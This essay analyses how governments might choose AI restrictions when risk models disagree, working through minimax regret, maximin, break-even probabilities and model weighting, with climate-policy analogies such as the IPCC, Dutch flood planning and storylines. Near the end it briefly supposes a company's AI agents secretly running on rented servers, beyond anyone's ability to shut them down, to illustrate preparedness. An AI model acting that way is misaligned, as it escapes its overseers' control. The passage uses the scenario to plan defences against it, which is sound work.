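A policy's regret under a model is how much worse it does than the best available policy would do if that model were right. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and a restriction costing 10 would halve the chance of it. One model puts the chance without the restriction at 0.4%, and another puts it at 20%.

Under the 20% model, the expected loss is 200 without the restriction. The restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe to 10%, so the expected loss falls to 110, including the restriction's cost of 10. A government that doesn't restrict AI therefore has a regret of 90 if this model is right.

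| Policy | Expected loss, 0.4% model | Expected loss, 20% model | Regret, 0.4% model | Regret, 20% model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't restrict | 4 | 200 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Restrict | 12 | 110 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Minimax regret means choosing the policy with the smallest largest regret, which here is to restrict.

Manski distinguishes minimax regret from the maximin rule, which compares policies only by their worst possible results. Under maximin, the cost of a needless restriction doesn't matter as long as the worst case improves. Maximin also favours the restriction here, because a loss of 110 is better than one of 200. But the two rules would disagree if the restriction cost 60. Its worst expected loss would be 160, so maximin would still favour it. Its regret under the 0.4% model would be 58, while the regret of not restricting under the 20% model would be only 40, so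 minimax regret would favour leaving AI unrestricted.

Manski also considers applying a policy to only part of a population, as a doctor might give half the patients one treatment and half another. In the original example, restricting about 92% of AI development would minimize the largest regret, assuming that costs and benefits are proportional to coverage. That assumption is much more reasonable for patients, because one patient's treatment usually doesn't affect another's health. If the remaining 8% included the most capable AI system, the restriction might prevent very little.

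### How much do the weights matter?

The more familiar approach is to weight the two models and choose the policy with the lower expected loss. The restriction is worthwhile if the average chance of catastrophe is above a break-even value:

break-even chance = cost / (fraction of risk removed × loss) = 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 2%

If w is the weight on the 20% model, the average reaches 2% when:

0.4% + w × 19.6% = 2%, so w ≈ 8%

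Someone who gives the 20% model a weight of 15% and someone who gives it 90% should therefore choose the same policy. Their disagreement would matter only if one of them put the weight below 8%. (If they pooled the estimates with the geometric mean of odds instead, the dividing line would be 39%.)

The other inputs can matter more than the weights. If the loss were 10,000, the break-even chance would be 0.2%, and the restriction would be worthwhile even under the 0.4% model. If the restriction removed only a twentieth of the risk, the break-even chance would be 20%, and nobody who gave any weight to the 0.4% model would have reason to support it. Most published estimates of AI risk give only the total chance of catastrophe. A government considering a restriction would often learn more from research into how well the restriction works than from a better way to weight those estimates.

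Minimax regret also implies a set of weights. When there are only two policies and losses rise in proportion to the chance of catastrophe, it picks the same policy as an average that gives half the weight to the lowest estimate, half to the highest and none to the rest. That average is 10.2% here, well above the break-even chance of 2%. A government that uses the rule acts as if these weights were right, whether or not anyone believes they are.

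### Which models and which policies are on the list

Minimax regret has the advantage that duplicate models don't affect it. Adding a hundred more models that give a 0.4% chance would leave every regret in the example unchanged, so nobody would need to trace how the models are related.

But a single extreme model can decide the result. Suppose the restriction still costs 10 and the only estimates are 0.4% and 2.5%. The largest regret is 8 for restricting and 2.5 for not restricting, so the rule selects no restriction. Adding one model that estimates a 20% chance raises the largest regret for not restricting to 90 and reverses the choice, however many models estimate 0.4%.

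Sceptics can't do the same in the other direction. Adding a model in which the risk is zero raises the largest regret for restricting only to 10, the cost of the restriction, while adding one in which catastrophe is certain raises the largest regret for not restricting to 490. With both models on the list, minimax regret would favour any restriction that halved the risk and cost less than 250, a quarter of the loss from the catastrophe.

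Manski wants the list to contain only credible possibilities, but he admits that credibility may be impossible to define in any deep way. He notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". So researchers who can't agree on weights will still have to agree on which models to include, which is a cruder choice because each model is either in or out.

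Climate policy has the same problem. Manski discusses a 2025 report that the US Department of Energy commissioned from five scientists known as contrarians. According to the report, no emission controls are economically justifiable if equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is below 2 °C, while a value above 4.5 °C would strengthen the case for immediate, aggressive controls. The report gives the models' range as 1.8 to 5.7 °C. If those thresholds were right, removing the high-sensitivity models could change which policy minimizes the maximum regret. Climate scientists have independent evidence for removing those models, but AI researchers have none for excluding Yudkowsky and Soares's argument or Narayanan and Kapoor's.

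The choice also depends on which policies are on the list. For example, the list could include both the restriction that costs 60 and a complete halt, which costs 100 and removes all the risk.

| Policy | Expected loss, 0.4% model | Expected loss, 20% model | Largest regret without the halt on the list | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't restrict | 4 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Restrict, at a cost of 60 | 62 | 160 | 58 | 60 |
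| Halt, at a cost of 100 | 100 | 100 | | 96 |

Without the halt on the list, the rule favours leaving AI unrestricted. Adding the halt makes it favour the restriction, even though nobody has chosen the halt. The halt would do so well under the 20% model that both other policies look worse there by comparison, and leaving AI unrestricted looks worst. Adding an option can't reverse the order of two policies when they are compared by expected loss, because each policy's expected loss stays the same whatever else is on the list. If this rule were used, campaigners on both sides would have a reason to argue about whether a halt is feasible, even if neither side expected one.

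### When a restriction could make things worse

So far the restriction has reduced the risk under both models. But a restriction in one country might push AI development toward less careful companies elsewhere. Suppose the restriction again costs 10, and that it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% under the first model but raises it from 5% to 10% under the second.

The expected loss from restricting is now 110 under either model, while the expected loss from not restricting is 200 under the first and 50 under the second. The largest regret is 60 for restricting and 90 for not restricting, so restricting is still the minimax-regret choice. If the restriction instead tripled the 5% chance, its largest regret would be 110, and not restricting would be the minimax-regret choice.

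The weights matter much more here. The restriction has the lower expected loss only if the first model has more than 40% of the weight, or more than 55% if the restriction triples the 5% chance. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model deserves 30% or 60% of the weight, but few who took the 20% model seriously in the original example would have given it less than 8%.

With equal weights, the restriction that doubles the 5% chance would lower the average risk from 12.5% to 10%. Neither model predicts that small improvement, which averages a large benefit under one model and a serious harm under the other.

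A government could look for another policy instead. Suppose that for the same cost of 10 it could build defences that cut the chance of catastrophe by a quarter, no matter who developed the AI. The expected loss would be 160 under the first model and 47.5 under the second. Both are lower than the loss from doing nothing, so in Manski's terms the defences dominate doing nothing, and the government can rule that option out without any weights. The choice between the defences and the restriction still depends on the weights.

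The government's choice also affects what it can learn. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* describes how policymakers can keep a false belief because the policy they base on it never produces evidence against it. In the original example, a safe outcome without the restriction would be 1.25 times as likely under the 0.4% model as under the 20% model. With the restriction in place, it would be only 1.11 times as likely, so years of safety would be even weaker evidence about which model was right. Lifting the restriction to get better evidence could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

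### Policies that rank the same in every model

The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were coming to agree that AI risk researchers should expect to need several models and should treat this as an advantage. Jackson and colleagues themselves suggest that two models can give very different estimates of the size of a loss and still rank the possible safety measures in the same order. This agreement on the ranking may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either model's numbers.

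Suppose one model of cybercrime estimates that three measures would prevent losses of $9 million, $6 million and $2 million a year, and another estimates $900 million, $500 million and $100 million. If the measures cost the same and a regulator can afford only one, it should choose the first measure under either model. But if each costs $50 million a year, none is worthwhile under the first model and all three are under the second. Agreement on the ranking helps a regulator choose between measures, but not decide whether any of them is worth the money.

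Models can also rank measures in the same order because they share a structure. Murray and colleagues calculate losses by multiplying four factors, including the number of attackers and the damage from each successful attack. In any model with this formula, halving the number of attackers prevents more losses than cutting the damage by a third, so two such models would agree on the order whatever numbers the researchers use. A model in which the remaining attackers become more active might give a different order, so its agreement with the other two would be more convincing.

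*Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* reports a test of climate policies across many simulated futures. An uncoordinated carbon tax was the most expensive policy in most of them. Cooperation between regions generally cut emissions faster, but it sometimes cost more than separate comprehensive policies. These results give a government good reason to be wary of an uncoordinated tax, but the government still has to decide how much it would pay for faster cuts. The share of simulations in which a ranking holds isn't a probability, so a ranking that holds in most simulated futures may not hold in the most probable ones.

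### Is this what climate scientists do?

Jackson and colleagues also support averaging several models. They compare this with climate science and epidemiology, where they say researchers use Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability given the data. For this they cite a general statistics tutorial from 1999 and Raftery and colleagues' 2005 study of weather forecasting.

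Their description doesn't fit most climate research. Manski and colleagues say that researchers have emphasised simple or weighted averages of climate models and only sometimes assigned Bayesian probabilities to them. Most published studies don't weight the models at all. Weather forecasters are the better precedent for Bayesian model averaging, but they get new results every day. The comparison with climate science therefore supports running several AI risk models but doesn't show that anyone could calculate Bayesian weights for them.

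Workshop participants also liked the idea of an institution similar to the IPCC, which would assess independently developed AI risk models and communicate an overall view. Climate models are less independent than this comparison suggests, since most belong to a few families. The participants also knew that the IPCC works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can put pressure on it. AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to put similar pressure on an AI equivalent.

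An AI panel could reduce this pressure by publishing break-even values as well as estimates of the risk. It might report that a restriction is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. Companies could still dispute the restriction's cost and effectiveness, but nobody would have to negotiate a single official probability.

### Storylines

Climate scientists can also describe severe outcomes without giving them probabilities. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as an account of past or plausible future events whose steps are consistent with physics and with each other. Scientists then study what would cause the events and whether those causes are plausible.

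In October 2011, for example, a cold front brought heavy snow to the Swiss Alps, and two days later a warm front brought rain that melted it. The resulting floods and mudflows blocked roads and a tunnel. Scientists can ask how the same sequence would unfold in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture toward the mountains, and such events would probably become more common in winter. In winter, frozen ground would absorb less of the water, but the colder snow would need more heat to melt.

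Storylines are especially useful when models disagree about the direction of a change. Warmer air holds more moisture, so scientists are confident that extreme rainfall will increase over the mid-latitudes as a whole, but in a particular region it could increase or decrease, depending on how the winds change. Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, argues that statements of confidence work well for global warming and its direct effects but not for changes in winds. Zappa and Shepherd therefore made separate storylines for Europe, based on different possible changes in distant influences, such as Arctic and tropical warming. For winter storms in central Europe and winter drying around the Mediterranean, the difference between the most extreme storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

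Storylines can also help people prepare. A 1995 report warned that a hurricane could flood New York's transport system, and later studies simulated particular storms. The city still opened a subway station at South Ferry in 2009, for about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012, and it stayed closed until 2017. But because transit officials knew which tunnels were likely to flood, they removed the electrical signals before the storm. Shepherd and colleagues think this allowed most of the subway to reopen within a week instead of perhaps a month.

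An AI company could use a storyline in the same way. It might imagine that a group of its AI agents starts running on rented servers without anyone knowing, and discover that nobody on duty at weekends has the authority to ask the server company to shut them down. Fixing this would take so little effort that the company wouldn't need to know whether the chance of such an event was 0.4% or 20%.

Deciding whether to take an expensive precaution requires a probability as well as a storyline. Suppose flood protection for the South Ferry station would have cost $100 million and a flood would do $550 million of damage. If the chance of a flood were 1% a year, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years, and the protection would be worth about $217 million. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the storyline would be the same, but the protection would be worth only about $27 million.

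A vivid, frightening story may also make an event seem more likely than it is, even though Shepherd and colleagues see storylines partly as a remedy for people's tendency to underestimate dangers they haven't experienced. Climate scientists can at least check each step of a storyline against physics, which isn't possible for the two endings of *AI 2027*.

The Netherlands deals with uncertainty about costs partly by spending in stages. Its Delta Commission examined each cause of sea level rise separately, including how each might develop under extreme warming. When a later study projected a higher rise, the government's flood programme commissioned research into what that would mean for the country's safety. The Dutch can revise their defences as evidence arrives because the sea rises slowly. A government could respond similarly to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, strengthening institutions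 as the smaller harms appear. If the decisive hypothesis is right, the clearest evidence might arrive too late to act on, so the government would have to pay for its main precautions while the models still disagreed.
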